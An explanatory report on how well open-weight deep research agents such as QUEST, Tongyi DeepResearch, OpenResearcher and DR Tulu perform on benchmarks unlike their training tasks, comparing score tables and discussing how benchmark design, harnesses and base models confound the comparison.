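# Do open-weight research agents hold up on benchmarks they were not trained for, and how can that be measured?

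## Research agents, their benchmarks and what counts as out of distribution

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and reasons over many steps, then returns a short answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such systems. Universities and companies have also released open-weight agents, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and an agent that leads on one benchmark often trails on another. Developers increasingly attribute these uneven results to training data, arguing that an agent does well on tasks that resemble its training tasks and worse on others. To test that explanation, we need to define what the agents do, how each benchmark scores them, and in what ways a task can be unfamiliar.

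### From question to answer

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a family of open-weight agents of the same name, gives a typical question: who was the architect of the house in which the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* spent decades? No single page is likely to contain all the facts needed to answer it. The agent has to identify the author as J. D. Salinger, find out where he lived, and then look for the designer of that house. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides this work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. An agent repeats the cycle until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on steps. In this example it has to plan sequentially, because it needs to know the town before it can search usefully for the house.

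To search, the model writes a request in a set format. Software outside the model runs the query and adds the results to the model's working text. The QUEST agents have four such tools: Google search, a page reader, Google Scholar and a Python interpreter for calculations. The page reader sends the page and the agent's stated goal ("find where Salinger lived") to a separate language model, GPT-5-mini, which returns only the relevant passages and a summary. If GPT-5-mini leaves out the town's name, the agent will not see it unless it visits the page again or finds the name elsewhere.

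In QUEST, when the agent has read so many pages that the working text grows too long, GPT-5-mini condenses the history into notes under three headings. Trusted claims are those the agent has checked against a source. Untrusted claims are those that other sources contradict. Uncertain claims need more work, and each is listed with a page to visit or a query to run. For the Salinger question, the notes might list the town as trusted and an architect's name from one property advertisement as uncertain, with an instruction to look for a second source. The agent resumes with only these notes. Once it has enough evidence, it writes the answer and includes the addresses of the pages that support it.

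In this report, the harness is everything around the model: the tools, prompts, limits and memory. Context management is the part of the harness that shortens or discards history. Developers handle it differently, and some agents discard the old text and start afresh.

### How developers train an agent, and what open weights allow

Developers build a research agent from a base model, a general language model without special training for research. Xie and colleagues built QUEST-35B, their largest agent, from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

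Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate recorded examples of good work. To get these examples, Xie and colleagues ran another open-weight agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on synthetic tasks and kept the runs that scored well enough, which covered about 7,000 tasks. The model learns to imitate the whole run, including which tools the agent calls and when.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no example to copy. The model attempts each task several times (eight in QUEST), a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the above-average ones more likely in future. The content of the score therefore matters a good deal. In QUEST the reward is

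R = 0.75 s + 0.25 f s

where s is the score for the task and f is the share of checkable citations that the cited pages support. A perfect answer without citations earns 0.75. A failed answer earns nothing however good its citations, because s multiplies both terms. An agent whose developers reward only a correct final answer gets no push toward citing at all.

An outside tester who has a model's weights can run the same model a year later, on tasks its developers never reported, in a different harness, or after further training. Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch and a second open-weight agent, OpenResearcher, to fill gaps in the published scores. Commercial systems are harder to retest because the companies do not disclose when they change them. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) could only record the dates on which they collected outputs from these systems.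 When Xie and colleagues later asked people to compare reports, the commercial models used in earlier studies were no longer available, so they had to use newer ones.

Open-weight agents don't always come with public training data, though Xie and colleagues released theirs, along with the training scripts. The weights are also only part of the system. QUEST's page reader and note-keeper both call a closed OpenAI model. Xie and colleagues could not reproduce the Qwen team's published scores for the base model on two benchmarks, although they had the weights and followed the published description of its context management. They suspect undisclosed differences in prompts, tool specifications and the handling of blocked websites.

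### Objective and open-ended tasks

Xie and colleagues divide research tasks by how their answers can be evaluated. Answers to objective tasks can be checked against outside evidence, while answers to open-ended tasks, usually reports, have to be judged on quality.

They then name three capabilities. Fact seeking, the ability to locate a specific piece of information through a chain of searches, belongs to objective tasks. Report synthesis, the ability to turn many sources into a coherent and readable report, belongs to open-ended tasks. Citation grounding, the ability to cite sources that support the claims made, applies to both.

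Xie and colleagues' class of objective tasks is broad. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by output, separating the search for one hidden fact from the collection of hundreds of easy facts into a table. A person could easily find any one entry in the table, so the difficulty is the volume. Both tasks are objective, but practice at one does not necessarily help with the other.

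Grading often relies on a rubric, which is a list or tree of criteria for scoring an answer, and on a judge model, which is a language model that does the grading. Judge models are used in both classes of task. For a short answer, the judge only checks whether two expressions mean the same thing, while for a report it may have to rate insight.

### The eight benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested QUEST on six objective benchmarks and two open-ended ones. They used text-only versions of GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For some smaller experiments, they used random samples of 130 questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and HLE, and the 100 English tasks of WideSearch. The task counts below are for the full test sets.

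| Benchmark | Tasks | Answer | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Short fact | Share of correct answers |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | Short fact | Share of correct answers |
| Mind2Web 2 | 120 | Cited answer, often with several items | Share of tasks that meet every criterion |
| WideSearch | 200 | Table | Match with a reference table |
| GAIA, text-only | 103 | Short answer | Share of correct answers |
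| HLE, text-only | 2,158 | Short answer | Share of correct answers |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | Report | Quality relative to a reference report |
| LiveResearchBench | 100 | Report | Average of several measures |

OpenAI's BrowseComp consists of questions that are hard to answer but whose answers are easy to check. Human writers composed them and, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not solve them. A question in this style asks for a fictional character who is known for humor, sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Each clue fits many characters, and the agent must name the one who fits them all. Scoring only compares the final answer with a reference answer,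 so agents get no credit for partial progress or citations.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps 830 of these questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The collection contains the evidence for every question, which annotators checked clue by clue, and many distracting pages. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the page that answers it may be a plain list that never states the number. As in BrowseComp, a judge model compares the agent's answer with the reference. Because the evidence documents are known, a tester can also measure how many of them the agent retrieved, and so distinguish failures to find the evidence from failures to reason about it.

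Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 130 tasks for *Mind2Web 2* that are closer to ordinary errands. They published 10 with their grading scripts for development and kept the scripts for the other 120 private. One task is to find five pieces of furniture, including a wardrobe, on IKEA's website within a budget. Stock and prices change, so there is no fixed answer, and each task has its own rubric tree with an average of 50 nodes. The lowest nodes are yes-or-no checks of whether facts are correct and whether the cited page supports them. If a node marked critical fails, the node above it, its parent, scores zero. Otherwise, the parent scores the average of the non-critical nodes directly below it, or 1 if there are none.

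Suppose the budget is a critical node directly below the root and the five items are non-critical nodes. An agent that gets four items right scores 0.8 if it stays within budget and 0 if it goes over. Gou and colleagues report the average of these scores as partial completion. Their success rate, which is the figure QUEST reports, counts only tasks with a perfect score of 1, so an agent with four correct items out of five fails even within budget.

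WideSearch has an even stricter requirement for completeness. In one of its 200 tasks, the agent must list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, English name, country, city and venue of each. The reference table has 533 rows. Grading software matches the agent's rows to the reference rows, checks dates and countries for exact matches, and passes cities and venues to a judge model, which allows for variant names. An answer that is not a valid table with the right columns scores zero.

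Wong and colleagues report a success rate for perfect tables and two F1 scores, one over rows and one over single cells. F1 combines the share of returned entries that are right with the share of required entries that the agent returned. An agent that lists 500 of the 533 concerts without an error gets a row F1 of about 97% and a success rate of zero. Xie and colleagues report a WideSearch "accuracy" of 60.6 for QUEST-35B, a label that matches none of the three scores. It is probably an F1 score, because the best system in Wong and colleagues' tests got only 5.1% of tables completely right.

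GAIA tests general assistants. *FALCA* (2026) describes the full GAIA set as 466 questions with unambiguous answers, which require combinations of browsing, logic, calculation, file handling and interpreting images or other media. To take an invented example, an agent might be given a spreadsheet of museum visits and asked for the average ticket price, when the prices appear only on the museums' websites. The agent has to work out which operations the task needs before it searches. Answers are scored by whether they match the reference answer. The 103-question text-only version leaves out part of what GAIA was designed to test.

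HLE is an expert-level exam across academic subjects, also scored by the share of correct answers. For a problem in advanced algebra, search may supply a definition or a theorem, but the agent still has to do the derivation. Xie and colleagues suspect that HLE and GAIA depend on expert reasoning as well as search, so a change in an HLE score could come from either.

DeepResearch Bench has 50 tasks in Chinese and 50 in English across 22 fields. Du and colleagues set the balance of fields from a log of some 96,000 user queries, and people with doctorates or at least five years of relevant experience proposed the tasks. A task of this type might call for a report on how ports could electrify their cargo equipment, with the costs and obstacles of each option. For each task a judge model sets weights and detailed criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and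 readability. It then scores the report side by side with a reference report, which Du and colleagues took from Google's research agent in April 2025. The final score is

score = T / (T + R)

where T is the weighted total for the tested report and R the total for the reference. Equal reports give 50%, and totals of 8 and 9 give 47%. A score in the high forties thus means "nearly as good as the reference", and has nothing to do with answering half the questions correctly.

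Du and colleagues check citations separately by counting how many claims the cited pages support. Xie and colleagues report only the quality score, on which an agent can do well even if its citations are weak.

LiveResearchBench has 100 expert-written tasks from daily life, business and academic work, according to *OpenJarvis* (2026). The tasks require current information from the web. For example, a company about to switch cloud storage providers might want to compare this month's prices and contract terms. *OpenJarvis* grades the reports using checklists and a judge model, while Xie and colleagues average all the benchmark's measures. There is no fixed set of correct answers, and *ScholarGym* (2026) notes that this makes verification costly and noisy.

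### Unfamiliar in what respect?

A benchmark is out of distribution for an agent when it differs in a stated respect from the tasks used in the agent's research training. This definition leaves out the base model's earlier training, which is usually too large and too poorly documented to compare with a benchmark. A hard benchmark is not necessarily out of distribution, since an agent may have practiced on thousands of BrowseComp-style puzzles and still fail most of the questions in BrowseComp itself.

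A benchmark can differ from an agent's training data in the form of its questions, among other ways. BrowseComp questions are riddles, and Gou and colleagues object that they differ systematically from what users ask. For an agent trained only on riddles, a plain shopping request is out of distribution, even though it may be simpler to understand.

A benchmark can change the subject of its questions while keeping their form. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) keeps the short, checkable answers and the chains of clues but draws its 300 human-verified questions from Korean contexts, with entertainment and media as the largest category. The useful sources will often be in Korean too, so a lower score alone would not show whether unfamiliar facts or unfamiliar language caused the drop.

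Researchers can change the document collection without changing the questions. *CORE* (2026) moves BrowseComp-Plus questions from their original collection of about 100,000 documents to a web collection of 553 million. Other people had assembled the larger collection for another purpose, and nobody made sure it contained the evidence needed to answer the questions.

An agent's tools can change while the questions and documents stay the same. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent explores the BrowseComp-Plus collection with terminal commands, without a search index. Switching to a different search engine is a smaller change that also counts. Chen and colleagues leave open how an agent trained with a search engine that matches words would perform with one that matches meanings.

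The length and form of the answer matter most when an agent tends to produce one kind of output. Wong and colleagues planned to test commercial deep research products but gave up because the products often returned long reports with several tables when the task called for one. Some of those reports may have contained the right facts, but the scoring software could not use them.

Differences in grading criteria are the hardest to see, because the tasks can look exactly the same. A correct answer without a citation passes on BrowseComp but fails under a rubric that requires a source. The judge model can also change. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade reports in 2025, whereas the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 as the judge in the benchmark's official setup. An agent whose developers tuned its reports to score well with Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be graded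 by a different standard on the same tasks.

Xie and colleagues claim in the heading of one of their findings that existing open-weight agents fall short on "out-of-distribution tasks". Those agents were trained on different data, so no single list of such tasks applies to all of them. BrowseComp-Plus illustrates the difficulty. When Xie and colleagues applied SFT alone to their base model, most objective scores rose, and BrowseComp-Plus was the only one of the six benchmarks that SFT hurt. Its questions come from BrowseComp, which SFT did not hurt, so the form of the questions is unlikely to be the cause. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's use of tools. The training runs had used several tools, but BrowseComp-Plus allows only one search tool, and after SFT the agent was more likely to call tools that were not allowed. This explanation is plausible, but BrowseComp-Plus also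 uses a fixed document collection instead of the live web, and the results don't separate the effects of the two differences.

After SFT, the form of BrowseComp-Plus's questions was familiar to QUEST-35B, but the benchmark's tools were new to it. OpenResearcher had trained in an offline setting much like that of BrowseComp-Plus, so the tools were familiar to it as well. The benchmark is therefore out of distribution in tools for QUEST-35B but not for OpenResearcher.

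## How released open-weight agents score across benchmarks

Xie and colleagues compared QUEST with three other open-weight agents: Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher and DR Tulu. They concluded from the scores that an agent's training data shapes what it does well. But the agents differ in more than their data, so we need to know how their developers built them to judge that conclusion.

### Four training recipes

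Alibaba's Tongyi Lab built Tongyi DeepResearch from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model with about 30 billion parameters. According to Xie and colleagues, it trained on synthetic questions with single answers, which is direct practice in finding facts. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports that it searched the live web during training.

OpenResearcher starts from a different model of about the same size, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Its training examples are long search runs, generated in a local environment where the agent searches a stored collection of documents instead of the live web.

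A team led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built DR Tulu, a much smaller agent, from Qwen3-8B. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT followed by RL, with three tools: a Google search that returns snippets, a page reader, and a search for paragraphs in scientific papers. The training tasks call for long answers with no single correct version, so the reward comes from rubrics that change during training. In the conference version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, new criteria draw on what the agent finds in its searches and on contrasts between its answers. For example, if some attempts at a medical question mention a recent trial and others miss it, a new criterion can reward the mention, even if nobody knew of the trial when the first rubric was written.

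For QUEST, Xie and colleagues took trending search terms from Google Trends and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 browse the web for material and write tasks based on it. The SFT set has 5,070 objective tasks and 1,958 open-ended ones. Each objective task has a rubric tree like those introduced in Mind2Web 2. For open-ended tasks, the judge follows DeepResearch Bench in using the same four headings and comparing the report with a reference report.

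Before SFT, the QUEST developers trained the models on about 1.4 million short exercises, a stage they call mid-training. Some exercises involved condensing a long search history into structured notes, and the others involved extracting the relevant passages from a raw web page. After SFT, the developers used RL to train the models on 864 objective tasks and 269 open-ended ones. Tongyi DeepResearch, whose runs QUEST had imitated during SFT, had failed every attempt at the 864 objective tasks.

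Xie and colleagues applied this recipe to two base models. They made QUEST-35B from the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They also made QUEST-30B from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model of Tongyi DeepResearch, to allow a fairer comparison at equal size.

### Scores on the eight benchmarks

The table gives the open-weight results that Xie and colleagues published. A dagger marks a score they obtained by running another team's agent with the benchmark's official evaluation scripts. The other scores for Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher and DR Tulu come from earlier publications.

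| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | DR Tulu | QUEST-30B | QUEST-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 26.3 | – | 37.0 | 45.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | 54.8 | – | 48.2 | 61.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7† | 14.8† | 1.6† | 28.6 | 30.7 |
| WideSearch | 37.3† | 19.2† | – | 54.2 | 60.6 |
| HLE | 32.9 | 19.6† | – | 24.6 | 37.2 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 64.1 | – | 69.0 | 80.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 35.4† | 45.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
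| LiveResearchBench | 56.3† | 61.3† | – | 74.1 | 68.2 |

QUEST-35B scores higher on BrowseComp (64.6) and BrowseComp-Plus (69.5) when the harness discards old history instead of condensing it. The table omits these scores because the other open-weight agents have no matching results.

Among the three agents with about 30 billion parameters, Tongyi DeepResearch leads on BrowseComp, HLE and GAIA. Its lead over QUEST-30B on GAIA is only 1.9 points, or two questions out of 103. OpenResearcher leads on BrowseComp-Plus, and QUEST-30B leads on the remaining four benchmarks.

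OpenResearcher scores 28.5 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus than on BrowseComp, while QUEST-30B scores 11.2 points higher and Tongyi DeepResearch only 1.1. BrowseComp-Plus should make the same questions easier for any agent, because its fixed collection contains the evidence for every question. OpenResearcher is 17 points behind Tongyi DeepResearch on the live web but 10 points ahead in the fixed collection.

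DR Tulu has only two scores in the table. It scores 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above the larger QUEST-30B. On Mind2Web 2 it scores 1.6, or about two of 120 tasks. Xie and colleagues concluded from this result that DR Tulu was good at reports but not at objective tasks, and did not test it further. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one benchmark. Mind2Web 2 counts only perfect answers, citations included, so an agent that found most of the facts could still score close to zero.

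Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*, the model's information page, lists a DeepResearch Bench score of 45.4, which appears to come from DR Tulu's own developers. The same page lists 18.2 for Qwen3-8B before this training, with the same search tools, and 39.0 after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the score therefore came from training, and reinforcement learning added the last 6.4 points.

### How much does training data explain?

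Xie and colleagues attribute each agent's lead to its training data. Tongyi DeepResearch was trained on single-answer questions and leads on three benchmarks that, in their view, rely heavily on fact seeking. OpenResearcher was trained offline and leads on the offline benchmark. QUEST-30B was trained on a mixture of tasks and leads on the most benchmarks. They infer that an agent's capabilities follow from its "data synthesis recipe".

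The OpenResearcher result supports this well. Its scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus differ by 28 points, which neither the model nor the form of the questions can explain, since both are the same. The search environment differs, and OpenResearcher was trained in one like that of BrowseComp-Plus. However, this is evidence about familiarity with an offline collection, not about the kinds of questions in the training data.

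For studying question types, the most useful comparison is between Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B, because they share a base model. We can also compare QUEST-30B and QUEST-35B, which share a training recipe but have different base models.

| Benchmark | QUEST-30B minus Tongyi DeepResearch (same base model) | QUEST-35B minus QUEST-30B (same recipe) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | −6.4 | +8.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +3.7 | +12.8 |
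| Mind2Web 2 | +11.9 | +2.1 |
| WideSearch | +16.9 | +6.4 |
| HLE | −8.3 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | −1.9 | +11.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| LiveResearchBench | +17.8 | −5.9 |

Scores differ more with the training recipe than with the base model on Mind2Web 2, WideSearch and the two report benchmarks, but the reverse is true on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus, HLE and GAIA. So an agent's scores on short-answer questions may depend more on which general model its developers started from than on how they trained it for research. Switching to a newer base model is enough to move QUEST from behind Tongyi DeepResearch to ahead of it on BrowseComp, HLE and GAIA.

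LiveResearchBench is the only benchmark on which QUEST-30B beats QUEST-35B, by 74.1 to 68.2. Xie and colleagues do not explain this. Both agents were trained with the same recipe, so training data alone cannot explain the difference. QUEST-30B's older base model may be better suited to writing the reports this benchmark requires, or the difference may be partly noise, since the benchmark has 100 tasks and uses a judge model for scoring.

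A model's size can also affect which benchmarks it does well on. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on the same SFT data. The 2-billion-parameter model stayed competitive on HLE and GAIA, which test short answers, but fell far behind the larger ones on DeepResearch Bench and LiveResearchBench, which test reports. Its training data included nearly 2,000 report tasks, so low report scores don't necessarily mean that a model wasn't trained to write reports.

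"Recipe" in the table's second column also covers more than data. QUEST-30B had mid-training exercises and a reward for supported citations, and it uses GPT-5-mini to condense its history. Any of these could contribute to its lead on Mind2Web 2 or LiveResearchBench.

The two agents' training histories also overlap, because QUEST learned from Tongyi DeepResearch's recorded runs. For objective tasks, Xie and colleagues kept only runs with a perfect score. When Tongyi DeepResearch failed a task, they told it what it had got wrong and let it try again. For open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 polished the final reports, and GPT-5-mini inserted citations into the answers before QUEST learned from them. Part of QUEST-30B's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch on reports could therefore come from imitating GPT-5.2's writing rather than from practicing a wider range of tasks.

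QUEST's training tasks also resemble two of the benchmarks on which it leads. The objective tasks borrow Mind2Web 2's rubric trees, and the judge for open-ended tasks uses DeepResearch Bench's criteria. These benchmarks therefore test QUEST on new questions but with familiar grading criteria. WideSearch is a better test of whether QUEST's skills carry over, because nothing in the training recipe matches its strict tables as closely. On WideSearch, QUEST-30B leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 16.9 points.

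That margin depends on a score the QUEST team obtained by running Tongyi DeepResearch. The same is true of Mind2Web 2 and LiveResearchBench, so on three of the four benchmarks where QUEST-30B leads, its developers ran both of its rivals of similar size. Tongyi DeepResearch's leads on BrowseComp, HLE and GAIA rest on published scores, as does OpenResearcher's lead on BrowseComp-Plus. Developers know the best settings for their own agent and tend to publish results on benchmarks where it does well. A table assembled in this way could therefore show each agent leading on the benchmarks its developers chose, even if nobody ran a rival carelessly and training data had little effect.

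OpenResearcher scores 19.6 on HLE, 13.3 points below Tongyi DeepResearch. This may be because its base model, Nemotron, has less expert knowledge than Qwen3, which Tongyi DeepResearch is built on. To check, we would need Nemotron's score in the same harness before research training.

### General models with the same search tool

Giving every model the same software rules out differences in tools as one reason for uneven scores. *KARL*, a March 2026 report from the AI research group at the data company Databricks, does this for ten general models. In its test suite, KARLBench, each model's only tool is a vector search, which finds passages close in meaning to the query. The search covers fixed document collections, so results don't depend on the state of the live web.

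KARLBench has six tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent has the familiar task of finding one entity that fits many clues. FinanceBench has 150 questions about company reports, which are often over 100 pages long. The agent may have to find two figures in a table and calculate the change between them. In QAMPARI, the agent must give complete lists, such as every country that has won a football World Cup. Its 1,000 questions average about 15 correct entities each.

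The other three tasks have longer answers. TREC-Biogen has 65 biomedical questions, each requiring a report based on a collection of nearly 27 million passages. FreshStack has 203 programming problems whose solutions are scattered through technical documentation and source code. PMBench has 57 questions about Databricks' internal notes, such as which customers raised concerns about governance and what those concerns were.

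Databricks' researchers grade all six benchmarks by nuggets, which are the individual facts an answer should contain. BrowseComp-Plus and FinanceBench answers have one nugget, so the agent is either right or wrong. On QAMPARI, each correct entity is a nugget. PMBench answers average about 10 nuggets, and an agent can get partial credit.

The original table groups the tasks as in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but those labels apply only to the models Databricks trained itself, not to the general models below. The last column averages FreshStack, FinanceBench, QAMPARI and PMBench.

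| Model | BrowseComp-Plus | TREC-Biogen | FinanceBench | QAMPARI | FreshStack | PMBench | Average of last four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44.7 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 52.9 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 55.8 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 42.8 | 51.9 | 34.7 | 52.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 53.3 | 34.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 86.7 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
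| GPT-5.2 | 47.8 | 62.0 | 80.3 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 32.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.5 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 39.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 50.2 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 46.1 | 62.3 |

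The open-weight models are GLM 4.5 Air, Qwen 3.5 397B and MiniMax M2.5. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen and MiniMax beat GLM by 11.1 and 11.8 points, but their leads shrink to 1.0 and 0.1 on the average of the last four tasks. A company that chose Qwen or MiniMax over GLM because of its BrowseComp-Plus score would get almost no improvement on those four tasks on average.

Higher scores on some benchmarks and lower scores on others cancel out in the average. Compared with GLM, Qwen scores 6.6 points higher on FinanceBench and 3.1 lower on QAMPARI. MiniMax scores 5.3 points higher on FinanceBench and 6.6 lower on QAMPARI, where it has the lowest score of all ten models. Both models lead GLM by the most on BrowseComp-Plus and FinanceBench, the two tasks with a single correct answer, and trail it by the most on QAMPARI, which requires complete lists. The differences on FreshStack (203 questions) and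 PMBench (57 questions) are at most 1.3 points, too small to interpret with so few questions.

We would expect this pattern if the developers of Qwen and MiniMax had concentrated on questions with one checkable answer. But *KARL* contains no evidence about their training data, and Qwen is also much larger than GLM 4.5 Air. The table shows that progress on BrowseComp-Plus need not bring progress on other benchmarks, but we can't determine the cause from it.

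Closed models also perform unevenly across benchmarks. GPT-5 beats GLM by 23.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 14.0 on FinanceBench but trails it by 1.5 on QAMPARI, a pattern close to that of Qwen and MiniMax. The later GPT-5.2 scores 20.5 points below GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus. The Claude models are relatively strong on questions whose answers have many parts. Sonnet 4.5 is 1.9 points behind MiniMax on BrowseComp-Plus but 15.5 ahead on QAMPARI and 5.9 ahead on TREC-Biogen.

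Claude Opus 4.6 beats GLM on all six tasks by at least 8.5 points. Its lead is largest on BrowseComp-Plus, at 31.2 points, and is 11.1 points on the average of the last four tasks.

The comparison is still somewhat uneven, even though the models share a tool. Databricks' researchers took each closed model's best result across three levels of reasoning effort. For every model in the table, they also took the better of two results, with and without compressing the history. On BrowseComp-Plus, the search index covers only the beginning of each document, which contains 86.5% of the evidence, so some agents might do better with tools that let them read the rest. The BrowseComp-Plus scores also come from a sample of 230 questions.

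### Newer agents and models

In December 2026, Ai2 released DR-Tulu2-4B, an open-weight agent with 4 billion parameters. Chen, Faria and colleagues trained it from Qwen3.5-4B with RL alone, so unlike QUEST, it did not learn by imitating another agent's runs. The training tasks come from DR-Anything, a system that starts with a document collection and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. For each seed, a research agent explores the collection and writes a question with a way to check the answer. The system then predicts what an agent would search for when answering, fetches the relevant web pages once, and stores them for local search. The developers used it to build training environments for the general web, science and finance.

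DR-Tulu2-4B was tested on ten benchmarks. The scores below are from Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026), a Japanese page that reproduces them from Ai2's own model description.

| Benchmark | Type of task | DR-Tulu2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Hard-to-find facts | 44.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | The same, in a fixed collection | 53.1 |
| SEAL-0 | Factual questions with unreliable search results | 46.8 |
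| DeepSearchQA | Multi-step questions, often with lists as answers | 57.7 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 78.7 |
| HLE | Expert-level exam | 31.7 |
| FinSearchComp | Financial search | 57.8 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Scientific research problems | 39.0 |
| HSCodeComp | Customs codes for products | 41.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Reports graded by rubric | 41.3 |
| Average | | 49.3 |

Chen, Faria and colleagues report that DR-Tulu2-4B leads all the open research agents they compared on nine of the ten benchmarks. It is 0.9 points behind Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times its size. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that it leads an agent built on Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by more than 8 points. The best earlier open agent in these tests, Tongyi DeepResearch with a separate model to summarize pages, averages 39.6. The best closed model that Local Model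 Watch lists, GPT-6.1 Sol, is well ahead of all these, with an average of 67.9.

A small agent can thus lead the earlier open agents on many kinds of task. That counts against the idea that open-weight agents must specialize, but two of the benchmarks, FinSearchComp and FrontierScience-Research, cover the same subjects as two of its three training environments. Its gains from training also vary widely. According to Local Model Watch, it outscores the untrained Qwen3.5-4B on all ten benchmarks, by 5.7 to 28.2 points. The average rises from 30.8 to 49.3.

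These results are hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' table, in which QUEST-35B beats Tongyi DeepResearch on all eight benchmarks. In Chen, Faria and colleagues' tests, QUEST-35B's average was no higher than Tongyi DeepResearch's 39.6, the highest of any earlier open agent. The choice of benchmarks could explain some of the difference, because the two comparisons share only BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus, HLE and GAIA.

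The choice of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, though. QUEST-35B's published scores are higher than DR-Tulu2-4B's on all four shared benchmarks: 45.5 against 44.6 on BrowseComp, 61.0 against 53.1 on BrowseComp-Plus, 37.2 against 31.7 on HLE, and 80.8 against 78.7 on GAIA. If DR-Tulu2-4B misses first place on only one benchmark, QUEST-35B must have scored below its published figures on at least three of these four when Ai2's team ran it.

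The two teams may have used different versions of the tests. Xie and colleagues used text-only questions for HLE and GAIA, and Ai2's BrowseComp-Plus score comes from BM25, a search method that matches words. The agents' software probably also matters. Ai2 notes below its chart of average scores and costs that the open agents "exclude a page summarizer". If this applies to the scores as well as the costs, QUEST-35B ran without the page reader it was trained with. Either way, two open-weight agents can rank differently depending on who tests them, even though both teams can download the same weights.

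*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the general models of late 2026 in a single harness. It measures how much of a subject a report covers. Each of its 144 tasks uses a Wikipedia topic and ten of its branches, each a chain of linked subjects. Every link becomes a criterion that the agent does not see, and a task has about 300 criteria on average. Breadth measures how many of the ten branches the report covers, and depth measures how far it follows the chains. The score for a task is the geometric mean of the two, so a report with no depth scores zero, however broad it is.

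All seven models in the table below search the same stored copy of Wikipedia with the same two tools. Most come from series that have usually had open weights (DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Google's Gemma), but Alibaba has generally not released the weights of its Qwen Max and Plus models.

| Model | Overall coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
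| GLM 5.2 | 45.3 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.6 | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.2 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.1 | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.0 | 30.4 | 34.8 |

MiniMax M3 and GLM 5.2 tie overall, and DeepSeek's lighter Flash model beats its Pro model by 3.4 points. Claude Opus 5, which used its own web search, has the highest score of the 16 systems tested, at 57.0. The table covers only one kind of task, so a model could do well on it and still fail at BrowseComp. The judge checks a report's content but not its writing quality or the accuracy of its citations.

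Huang and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8 Max with Alibaba's own web search. Its overall coverage was 36.5, which is 11.4 points lower than with the stored Wikipedia. The criteria come from Wikipedia, which probably favors an agent that searches only Wikipedia. Even so, changing the search setup moved this model's score by more than the 8.7-point gap between first and fifth place in the table.

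## How to measure a profile and its spread

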